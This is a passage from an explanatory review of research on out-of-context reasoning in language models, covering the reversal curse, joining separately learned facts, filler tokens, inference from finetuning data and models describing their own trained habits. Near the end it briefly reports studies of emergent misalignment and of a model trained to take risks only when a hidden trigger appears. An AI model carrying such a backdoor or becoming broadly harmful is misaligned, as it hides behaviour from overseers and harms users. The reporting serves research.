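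Coda-Forno and colleagues even produced the failure in the forward direction. They trained a masked model on sentences of the form "A > B", where ">" stands for the relation, and never hid B. When they asked it to complete "A > ___", in the same order as in training, it scored 0%. Many developers finetune chatbots to predict only the answers, not the users' questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that facts in those questions may likewise influence a model's answers without the model learning to state those facts.

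However, the reverse entry is more than a crude link between two names. For the symbols and the nonsense comparisons, the researchers gave the repaired models a false prompt in which B took A's place, such as "glon are more dangerous than ___" after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon". The models never answered "femp", as they would have if B simply triggered A. They also had to use what they had learned in a sentence form they had never seen for that fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues accept that, judged by behaviour, masked training may count as real generalisation.

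Another of their results suggests that the two entries may not be independent. When they varied what training hid in the symbol sentences, the left-to-right model succeeded to some degree whenever training sometimes hid A. But the masked model succeeded reliably only when it had to predict both A and B during training. If its reverse entry were independent of the forward one, training it to predict B shouldn't have mattered.

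### Looking for a link inside the model

Coda-Forno and colleagues also recorded activity in the repaired models' feed-forward layers, which Geva and colleagues had described as key-value memories, at the point where the model fills in the answer. They did this for 20 facts in both directions and measured the cosine distance between the recordings, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

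The two recordings weren't closer to each other than to those for other facts, though they should be if a model retrieved one stored fact for both questions. In the masked model, the reverse of a fact was about as far from the original as an unrelated fact was. In the left-to-right model, facts with the same source were closer together, but the reverse was still far from the original.

A fact and its reverse could be far apart and still have a regular connection. In some language models, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen", so subtracting one vector from the other gives a similar result for both pairs. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether "the reverse of this fact" is also a recognisable step. For each fact they calculated

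Δ_rev = fact − its reverse

Δ_other = fact − another fact

and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The other fact shared the source, shared the relation or was unrelated. Guessing would give 50%.

In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs that shared a source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models store the reverse as an additional entry, rather than deriving one direction from the other by a standard step.

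These measurements are weaker evidence than the zeros in the table. The model is about to produce B in one recording and A in the other, so its activity should differ at that point even if both answers came from a single record. The comparison with unrelated facts only partly controls for this. The probe's results for the masked model also suggest that a fact and its reverse share something that unrelated facts don't, perhaps only the entity. The distances suggest that the left-to-right model groups its facts more by entity, but the probe suggests that the masked model does.

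The probe also looks only for linear connections, and Coda-Forno and colleagues note that it could miss a nonlinear one. The family models trained by Kim and colleagues show how a probe can miss a connection. In the model that had learned to reverse facts, predicting a relative's vector by adding a fixed step for each relation did about as well as picking one of three candidates at random. But a probe that combined the two people's vectors through a matrix for the relation was right more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, so the model had a usable link between the two directions that a search for fixed steps alone would have missed. Kim and colleagues compared people's vectors rather than whole facts, so their result doesn't contradict Coda-Forno and colleagues', but a link that the linear probe couldn't detect may still exist.

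### Writing the fact into the entity itself

All these repairs change weights throughout the network. If an experimenter changes only each entity's vector, any new information has to be stored in vectors that the model uses whether the entity comes first or second. This should favour a single record over two.

In *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to the vocabularies of Llama 3, Mistral and a smaller Llama model. They trained only the new tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them as input, and kept the rest of each model fixed. The training data consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one new token equals another. To test symmetry, they trained on "a equals b" and asked whether b equals a.

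The score is the probability of the correct answer divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so 0.5 is chance. With the minimum information needed to infer the answers, Llama 3 8B scored 0.75 on symmetry and Mistral scored 0.65. With extra examples of the other properties of equality, Llama 3 scored between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on how far apart the tokens were in the chain of equalities, while Mistral scored between 0.40 and 0.49. When the facts were in the prompt, Llama 3 scored 0.81.

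Shaki and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a linguistic problem caused by the ambiguity of "is", which can mean either "equals" or "has this property". Their experiment doesn't support this, because both tokens are in the question. The model only has to judge whether they belong together, and never has to produce a when given b. Shaki and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model may consider "B is A" true without being likely to write it, which is reasonable. But GPT-3 failed to retrieve the name, as did Zhu and colleagues' models, which knew what the relations meant. Training in Shaki and colleagues' experiment rewarded only "yes" and "no", so Coda-Forno and colleagues' results suggest that the models in it wouldn't produce the new tokens as answers either.

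The embeddings contain something like a shared record. Shaki and colleagues averaged over ten training runs and found that tokens from the same set of equals formed a clear cluster. Closeness is symmetric, so a model that uses it to judge whether a equals b would give the same answer for whether b equals a. Training on "a equals b" can also adjust both embeddings at once, because both tokens are part of the input. In the version they published in November 2025, Shaki and colleagues write that the core reasoning seems to happen during training, not when the model answers.

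Closeness is less useful for relations that have a direction. After training that included "a is less than b" for neighbouring tokens, Llama 3 was asked whether b is less than a. It gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.12, so it usually accepted both orders. For tokens nine places apart, the probability was 0.97, and the averaged embeddings lay in order along a curve, much like those of ordinary numbers. A bias towards agreeing may explain part of the error on neighbours. It may also have helped with equality, because a true equality is still true when reversed.

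Writing a fact into the entity's own embedding therefore changes the recognition results, though unevenly. These results do not show whether it would help a model retrieve the name.

### Changing one direction and checking the other

A model that passes the reversal test can get from B to A. Coda-Forno and colleagues' zero scores show that it may do so only because it was also trained to predict A from B. A separate entry for that direction would be enough to produce the right answer, but passing doesn't prove that the model has two entries. Wang and Sun's architecture gives an entity the same vector as subject and as answer, and the identity sentences that Ma and colleagues added contain no reversed facts, so these repairs are better candidates for storing a fact once and using it in both directions.

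Editing is a more informative test. Kim and colleagues' successful family model passed it, which is the best evidence so far that a left-to-right transformer can store a relation once and use it both ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues didn't edit their repaired models, so their results don't show whether those models would pass.

The difference matters when facts change. Suppose a model stores who runs a company as two entries, and its developer later finetunes it with next-token prediction on sentences that name the company before its new head. The model could then give the new name when asked who runs the company, but still name that company when asked what the former head runs.

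## Can a model join facts it learned separately?

Reversing a fact takes only one premise. Out-of-context reasoning is harder, and more useful, when a model has to act on a description without having seen an example, or combine what it learned from separate documents.

### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots but never showed it an answer from any of them. They then gave it a chatbot's name and a question and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would.

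The model failed when its training data repeated each description of an invented chatbot 300 times in the same words. It scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning, and Berglund and colleagues think the difference was noise in the scoring. When they had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 different ways, the score rose to 17%. Without these paraphrases, a model that saw examples of other invented chatbots responding to prompts did no better than one that had not been finetuned.

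With enough data, even the smallest models learned the descriptions well enough to recall a chatbot's task when asked about it in new words. Acting on the descriptions was harder, and larger models did it better.

The next test required the model to combine facts from two documents. The prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to connect the company with Pangolin and Pangolin with German. The best model, a Llama-1 with 13 billion weights, scored 9% on average, although these runs also included examples of other chatbots. With one version of the prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. The prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin, so they must have used both facts.

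Even weak knowledge of this kind can matter if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues trained a small Llama-1 model to write film reviews, giving up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Models previously trained on documents about Pangolin soon wrote in German 88% of the time. Models trained without those documents never received the larger reward.

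### Ruling out shortcuts

With real facts, a model may get the right answer because the first item and the answer appeared together in its training data, or because the answer is a common guess. Yang and colleagues tried to exclude both shortcuts. They couldn't inspect most models' training data, so they searched about 4.8 billion public documents and dropped every question whose first item and answer occurred in the same document, which left only 7,232 of roughly 100,000 questions. To catch guesses, they also asked each question with the first item removed, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year an unnamed person was born. If the model still gave the right answer, they didn't count that question. They scored each model only on questions for which it could state both single facts correctly.

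| Model | All questions | Country as bridge entity | Year as bridge entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its steps. On a similar set of questions without the filters, models scored about three times as high on average.

The overall scores are weak evidence about two-hop questions in general, because the bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because training text often presents facts about a country together or already combined. Their filter wouldn't prevent this. It removes documents that link a particular person to a particular national anthem, but the model may still have read about the anthem of some other person's native country.

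The strongest evidence that pretraining can teach a model to join facts comes from OLMo 7B, a model whose developers published its training data in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions for which OLMo knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it learned the single facts before the combined answer. The first item and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence, so these successes are hard to explain as memorisation, though there are only 13 of them.

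### Two invented facts, or only one

Balesni and colleagues avoided such shortcuts by making up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the finetuning data included both facts and a question that required combining them, so that the model could practise joining facts. For the other 243, it included only the two facts, in separate documents and in 30 wordings each. They then tested the model on the combined questions for these 243 pairs.

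Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts, and they did well when they could write out the entity linking two facts. When they had to answer without writing it out first, all four scored at chance. In the two models whose probabilities could be measured, the correct city was about as probable as one taken from another question. GPT-3 had shown the same pattern in the reversal test.

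One possible reason is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. A forward pass goes through the layers in sequence, so the model must identify Hay before it reaches the layer that holds Hay's birthplace. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation anyway by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second, but the model still failed. Training it to represent the bridge entity partway through the forward pass didn't help either, because it learned to do this only for the pairs it had practised.

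Accuracy rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. This result is weaker evidence of reasoning, since the model also learns from such a document to predict the final city directly from the first name. Llama 3 also answered some questions when the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs.

The most informative result came from combining an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both. Assuming few of its correct answers were guesses, it answered about three in ten of the questions for which it knew both facts.

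Balesni and colleagues speculate that the failures come from the two roles of the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer, and separately learns to continue a sentence in which it has read "Hay". In a two-hop question, it has to use its internal representation of an answer as if it had read the name, and that representation may have the wrong form. Writing "Hay" down solves the problem because the model can then read it. Wang and Sun gave a similar explanation for the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact is enough to make a difference.

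### Recent models and filler tokens

Later models join facts from pretraining far more often. Greenblatt tested them on unusual combinations, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. In a three-hop example, the model has to name the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. It has to get from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska, the 37th state, and from Nebraska to goldenrod without writing out the intermediate steps.

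| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4's two-hop result is close to what Yang and colleagues found for GPT-4o on questions with years, which suggests that the later improvement isn't just due to easier questions.

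Filler tokens raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. These tokens sit between the question and the answer and contain no information about the question. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300. The model runs its usual calculations at each of these tokens and can use the results when it answers. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop ones, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%.

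Filler gives a model more room for calculation but doesn't add layers, so a chain of lookups still has to fit within the same number of layers. The scores are consistent with such a limit. Gemini 3 Pro scores 60% on two-hop questions. If each extra hop also succeeded 60% of the time, it would score 36% (0.6²) on three-hop questions and about 22% (0.6³) on four-hop ones. Its three-hop score of 34% is close to this prediction, but its four-hop score is far below it. The comparison is rough because the longer questions also use a different mix of facts.

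In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what happens inside two open models as they process filler. They asked questions such as what the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana is. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. With filler, the newer Kimi K2.5 improved from 39% to 48% at adding two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

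In the addition task, Brauer and colleagues could read the first number from DeepSeek V3's activity at the early filler tokens and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer when the model got it right. When the model got it wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. To test whether the model used this activity, they gave it a question that added a number to one remembered fact, and replaced the activity at the filler tokens with activity from a question about a different fact. With 100 dots as filler, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time. But adding two numbers is easier than a two-hop question in one respect, because the model can look up both facts independently.

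Greenblatt's results have several caveats. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply and marked any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have been hidden, but Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated the scores. The near-chance results on four-hop questions are also evidence against inflation, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too. The questions come from a limited set of templates, and scores depend on which facts they use. With better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%. Greenblatt also relied on odd combinations of facts to prevent shortcuts, and didn't search documents as Yang and colleagues did.

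Joining facts may be hard to learn even when a model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026), Allen-Zhu tested models on two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt. Only models with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text reached about 50% accuracy, and most others were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the best models' advantage. Stronger models can do much better. Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly when Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question.

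### What small transformers learn, and in what order

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can't tell from tests why a real second fact helps the model join two facts. When they train small transformers from scratch, they can control whether each fact appears only on its own or also as part of a combined question.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that transformers can learn to join stored facts, but do so reliably only if training continues long after they have memorised the training data. This delayed generalisation is called "grokking".

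Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, followed the process in more detail. Their facts linked arbitrary symbols. All the facts appeared in training on their own, and most also appeared within two-hop questions. The models went through three stages:

1. They memorised the facts and the two-hop questions, but answered almost no new questions.
2. They began to answer new questions that combined facts already used in other two-hop questions.
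3. More slowly, they learned to use a fact they had seen only on its own as the first step of a two-hop question.

Ye and colleagues took facts that appeared in two-hop training questions and removed only the questions that used them as the second step. The models then failed on new questions that needed those facts as the second step, though they could still use them as the first. Models learned to use a fact as the second step sooner when it had appeared more often in that position.

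The difference follows from the way a transformer processes text. If the input for a single fact is "Russ, spouse" and the input for the two-hop question is "Russ, spouse, birthplace", the model has processed the same text in both cases when it reaches "spouse", so it performs the same calculations. Training on the single fact therefore also trains the first step. Training on the second fact does not train the second step in this way, because that fact's input begins with "Hay", which the two-hop question never mentions.

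A model can find the bridge entity and still fail to answer the question. In the first stage, Ye and colleagues could already read the bridge entity from a middle layer for 92% of the facts used in two-hop training questions, yet the models couldn't answer new two-hop questions. The models improved as they came to represent the bridge entity more consistently. At first, the vector for Hay depended on which fact had led to her. Later, the vectors produced by different facts became more alike, and a vector taken from one question could replace the corresponding vector in another.

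### Why the second step fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in a similar eight-layer model and traced the failure to its upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output token. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they haven't learned to do for facts that appeared only on their own.

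A small extension of the associative matrix shows what goes wrong. Give each item one vector as a cue, Φ_in, and another as an answer, Φ_out. Suppose that all the vectors have length 1, that different items' cue vectors are perpendicular, and that the same is true of their answer vectors. A table that links a to b and b to c is then

W = Φ_in(a) Φ_out(b)ᵀ + Φ_in(b) Φ_out(c)ᵀ

Looking up a, and using the result to look up the next entry, gives c a score of

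Φ_in(a)ᵀ W W Φ_out(c) = Φ_out(b) · Φ_in(b)

So the second lookup works only to the extent that b has the same representation when it is the answer to the first lookup and when it is the cue for the second. The score can be 0 even when both facts are in the table.

Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this quantity. They compared the bridge entity's vector in layer 5, where the second step begins, with its vector in layer 1 after the model had read its name. The similarity was −0.003, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

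They then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the model passed its output through the same layers again. The similarity rose to 0.81. On questions that combined two facts that had each appeared only on their own, accuracy rose from near chance to 84%. In other versions of the experiment, including two with real facts from Wikidata, accuracy was between 54% and 66%. The model hadn't been trained to join these facts, but reusing the same layers let it retrieve a fact at either step.

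This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues couldn't solve the problem by moving the second facts to later layers. Those layers learned "Hay was born in Showing" from sentences that contained the name "Hay", so they may have learned to retrieve the fact only when the model had read the name.

### Why real facts join more easily

Ye and colleagues' finding fits the experiments with Llama 3 well. When both facts were new, the model had never used the second one as a second step. When the second fact was real, such as who created the programming language Scala, pretraining may have included texts that used it that way, by mentioning the language indirectly and then naming its creator. If so, Llama 3 should struggle to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test that combination.

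Another suggestion, that a model has seen real entities in more contexts, both as the answer and as the subject, can't be the whole explanation. Hay appeared in both roles, in 30 wordings of each fact, and the models still failed. In Zhang and colleagues' data, each entity was the subject of 20 facts and the answer to an average of about 20 others, but this didn't help with facts that had appeared only on their own. More contexts may still help indirectly, since a fact that appears in many texts has more chances to appear as a second step.

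In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested how practice at combining facts affects a model's ability to join them. They used Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, which are in ordinary English, and gave each person a friend and an enemy. Small GPT-2 models answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding combined facts about some of the people to pretraining raised the two-hop score for those people to as much as 76%. The score for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine versions of the extra data.

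The 76% may partly reflect recall, because the pretraining text had already stated combined facts about these people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to join facts. Extra text that always named the friend before giving the friend's birthday left the score at about 2%, while extra text that omitted the friend's name raised it to between 54% and 71%. When the friend is named, the model can predict the birthday from a single fact, so it isn't trained to find and use the bridge entity without stating it.

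These models are tiny by current standards, and Ye and colleagues present their results only as preliminary guidance about large models. Gemini 3 Pro's training data may combine facts in so many ways that most well-known facts appear as the second step somewhere, or the model may have learned a more general method. Greenblatt's scores fit either explanation.

### What this means for the three accounts

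The lookup-table account predicted that a model would fail to join facts unless one entry's output could serve as the next entry's cue, and Zhang and colleagues found something very close to this inside their model. The account must be extended, though, because ordinary transformers do learn to join facts they have been trained to join. The simplest explanation is that this training creates another entry for the second fact in the upper layers, cued by the model's internal representation of the bridge entity. A model would then store a fact separately for each step at which it can use it, much as it often seems to store a fact separately for each direction.

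On the compressor account, a model should learn to join facts once joined facts are common in the text. The small models do this up to a point. Zhang and colleagues' training data contained 273,600 two-hop questions, with 2,000 possible answers. Storing each answer separately takes log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 bits, or about 3 million bits for all the questions. Storing a second copy of the 38,000 facts behind those questions takes only about 420,000 bits. A rule that used the first copy twice would need even less storage and would also work for the remaining facts. The looped model shows that a transformer can learn such a rule when its design encourages it, but ordinary training did not produce one.

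The results with invented facts are the hardest for the world-model account to explain. If a model stored Hay as one thing linked to both Russ and Showing, it shouldn't need practice to get from one to the other. The account better explains results with familiar things. The successes with programming languages and countries, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores, would make sense if pretraining builds usable records of well-known entities. Ye and colleagues saw part of such a record form, as different routes to the same entity came to produce similar vectors. But in their models, a shared representation gave access only to facts that had already served as a second step. To test whether larger models still have this limit, researchers could teach a recent model one new fact about a familiar entity, then ask a two-hop question that needs the new fact for its second step.

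## Can a model infer structure that no document states?

*Connecting the Dots* showed that GPT-3.5 could infer things that no document states, in several quite different settings. This looks harder than joining two invented facts stated in separate documents, which models usually fail to do.

Treutlein and colleagues tested inductive OOCR with five tasks, using GPT-3.5 for all of them, GPT-4 for four and Llama 3 for one.

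| Task | Hidden value | What one document contains | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The real cities behind five code numbers | The distance or direction between a coded city and another city | 25,225 |
| Coins | How biased each of four coins is | The result of one flip | 6,000 |
| Functions | The rules behind 19 random names, such as x + 14 | One input and its output, or a combination of functions | 96,000 |
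| Mixture of functions | Which two of five rules are in use | Three inputs and outputs for one of the two rules, with no name | 6,000 |
| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of four to six variables is odd or even | 32,000 |

### How much each document reveals

The code numbers in the Locations task stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden city, so the model couldn't simply guess a city near a known one. The researchers also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km, converted about half the distances to miles and rounded them to the nearest hundred. A single distance places the hidden city somewhere on a large circle, and finding the exact point usually takes two more distances.

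Every prompt, in training and in the test, explained that a company encodes real cities with ID numbers. This made the task easier, because the model only had to work out which city "City 50337" referred to, not discover that the name stood for a real city.

A single coin flip reveals almost nothing. Half of the models saw biased coins that favoured one side 70% of the time, and the other half saw coins that favoured it 80% of the time. After n flips, the expected numbers of heads are 0.7n and 0.8n, with standard deviations of about 0.46√n and 0.40√n. Choosing between the two with 90% accuracy requires a gap that is large compared with this spread:

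0.1n ≥ 1.28 × (0.46 + 0.40)√n

This gives n ≈ 121, close to the exact figure of 122 in *Connecting the Dots*. A model must combine evidence from at least that many flips to reliably tell the two kinds of coin apart.

Some parity documents reveal the value of a single variable. The same variable could appear more than once in a sum, and A + A + B + B + C is odd exactly when C is 1. Of the sums of four, five and six variables, only those of five can do this alone. If the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of all the documents would reveal a variable this way, though the model would still have to learn that pairs cancel out.

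In four of the tasks, the model can attach its conclusion to a label such as "City 50337". The mixture task has no labels. The model sees inputs and outputs for rules such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", with no hint that the documents draw on a fixed pair of rules.

### What the models could answer

For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues' baseline was how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different label, such as "x + 14" when the question named some other function. With 19 functions, picking a definition at random would score 1/19, or about 5%.

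These are GPT-3.5's results for functions, given as the average probability of a correct answer:

| Question | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write a definition of the function | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Choose the right description from five | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Give an input that produces a stated output | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Apply one function to the output of another | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The last row is the weakest result and also the least strict test. The model had practised combining eight of the functions, because the task was otherwise too hard, and the test used nine of the other eleven. The model had no practice with the other kinds of question. For example, its training included no examples of defining a function. The text of the paper gives the advantage over the baseline in the last row as 6 percentage points, although the two scores differ by 15.

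In the Locations task, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a typical food from five options, it gave the right one a probability of 57%, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The food question is a kind of two-hop question, since the model has to get from the code to the country and then to the food. As with Llama 3 and programming languages in the previous section, the model learned the first step in finetuning and already knew the second.

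GPT-3.5 gave the correct values of the parity variables an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Both sizes of Llama 3 also beat the baseline. On coins, GPT-3.5 could usually identify which side a coin favoured and use this to place a bet. GPT-4 could also tell biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-3.5 couldn't. When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model gave 0.8 the higher probability, but models trained on 0.8 gave it a higher probability than those trained on 0.7. The researchers could therefore use these probabilities to tell which coins a model had seen. This worked in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

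### Where the inference was unreliable

Some of the failures are hard to explain. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it seems to have learned that the function added something small. It also had trouble with rules that combine multiplication and addition, such as 3x + 2. The functions' random names could cause errors too. When a name began with "py", the model sometimes answered with the text that Python displays for a function object (its name and memory address) instead of a definition. Treutlein and colleagues warn that results for single functions are noisy.

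The result also depended on the choice of famous cities. If the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby places in Turkey. It could tell Paris from London but had difficulty telling Paris from a small French city. The 56% success rate therefore applies to places that a model is already likely to name.

The models did worst on the mixture task. They learned to predict the training data almost perfectly, but were only somewhat better than the baseline at picking the two rules from a list of five.

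Even so, finetuning worked better than putting similar documents in the prompt. With up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did worse than the finetuned models on all five tasks, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. This comparison favours finetuning, which used thousands of examples, and the researchers chose tasks that would show inductive OOCR. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 made little difference. If GPT-3.5 can't infer the city from documents in its prompt, the finetuned model is unlikely to infer it by recalling all its training documents when asked. It probably learned the city's identity during training.

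### Why a model can invert a function but not a fact

The third row of the functions table seems to contradict the reversal curse. In training, the input always came before the output. In testing, the model was given an output of the function "qwyxbb", −76, and had to give the input, −75. GPT-3.5 could often do this, but GPT-3 scored zero when it had to name an invented person from a description.

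Luck alone doesn't explain the inversion score. Five of the 19 functions, such as the remainder after dividing by 2, give the same output for many inputs, and the researchers accepted any input that worked. Random guessing would score about 11% overall, which matches the baseline, and almost all of that would come from these five functions. Even if the model got all five right every time, it would have needed to average about 46% on the other 14 to reach 60% overall, assuming each function counted equally.

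Treutlein and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reversal curse doesn't apply. The functions are simple rules instead of arbitrary links between new names, and the model already learned to invert such rules in pretraining. On this explanation, the model links the name "qwyxbb" to the rule "subtract 1", inverts the rule to "add 1", and calculates −76 + 1 = −75, without ever looking up the pair (−75, −76) backwards.

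A second set of functions supports this explanation. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on functions that add or subtract constants as large as 883, using inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. If they used as much data as before, each of the 20 functions had about 2,400 plain examples, spread over 3,998 possible inputs. More than half of the input-output pairs would then never have appeared as plain examples in either order. The models could still invert the functions, so they can't have relied only on reading stored pairs backwards. They also probably hadn't memorised many examples of "add 883" in pretraining.

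The two tests also differ in which part they reverse:

- Functions in training: name, input → output
- Inversion test: name, output → input
- Reversal test: description → name

In the inversion test, the prompt contains the function's name, and the model has to get from the name to the rule, as in training. In the reversal test, the model has to produce the name. A model that can only go from a label to what it stands for could therefore pass the inversion test and fail the reversal test.

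Success on reversed questions depends more on whether the model can calculate the answer than on whether it has learned to invert the relation. The small models that Zhu and colleagues trained on invented families had learned that "son" is the counterpart of "father", but they still did badly when the question put the names in the other order. If subtracting 1 from a number gives −76, a model can find the number by adding 1 to get −75. But it can't calculate "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "mother", so it has to retrieve the name from its weights.

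"Subtract 1" takes only a few bits to specify and covers every input, whereas the random pairing of 1,000 names and descriptions in the earlier example takes about 8,530 bits. Unlike a formula, the pairing can't be inverted without either a separate route from each description to its name or a search through all the names.

If this is right, a model should fail to invert a function that has no formula, such as a random list matching each number to another. The tests with arbitrary symbols come close to this case. Coda-Forno and colleagues used next-token prediction to train models on thousands of examples of each relation and its inverse, but the models could not reverse the held-out facts.

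More recent work supports this. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that ordinary finetuning failed completely on strict reversals, even with several attempts, and that they remained difficult for models trained to reason before answering. Such a model can check a name against the description it learned in the forward direction, but it has to think of the right name first.

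The explanation also predicts that if the link from City 50337 to Paris is arbitrary and runs in one direction, the model should be unable to produce the number when asked for the code for Paris. Nobody seems to have tested this on the coded cities. *Connecting the Dots* does include questions that it calls "reversal", such as which coded city is in France, and the models did well on some of them. But these prompts always included the possible labels, so the model could check each one in the forward direction and never had to recall a label. Calderon and colleagues found with real facts that a list of options can remove most of the difficulty of a reverse question.

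### Models that describe their own habits

The hidden value can also be one of the model's own habits. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option in various invented situations. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the training data never labelled either option as risky or safe. A model trained to take risks then described its attitude to choosing between lotteries as "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

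In a follow-up that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes, Plunkett and colleagues asked models for more precise answers. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using random weights for different attributes, much as a buyer might care twice as much about price as size. The models could accurately report the weights without seeing any of their own choices in the prompt. Their accuracy is harder to explain as a general association with risk, because the weights were random.

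Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether a model's description of itself changes when its behaviour does. They first finetuned GPT-4.1 on data known to cause "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task, such as giving wrong answers to trivia questions, makes a model harmful in general. They then finetuned it on data that reverses the effect. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned models rated themselves.

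The harmfulness ratings could have a simpler explanation. A model that gives toxic answers to many questions may also give them to questions about itself, and would stop when further training made its other answers normal again. This explanation works less well for reports of random weights.

Models can also learn a habit without being able to report it. In one of Betley and colleagues' tasks, a model is trained to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, then tested on whether it can report having such a trigger. Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. It learned almost perfectly when to take risks, but its answers about the trigger were worse than before finetuning.

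Models' knowledge of their own behaviour appears to be limited. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights was enough to make it describe itself, but that what the model had learned was specific to one domain. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to a user who disagreed. The correlation between the predictions and what the models did was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28.

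These results don't contradict Betley and colleagues' findings. Training a model on one consistent and unusual choice gives it a strong signal about one trait, which the general knowledge in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment couldn't have included. But the finetuned models' answers are better evidence that training can teach an unstated value than that a model can examine itself.

### Old bird names

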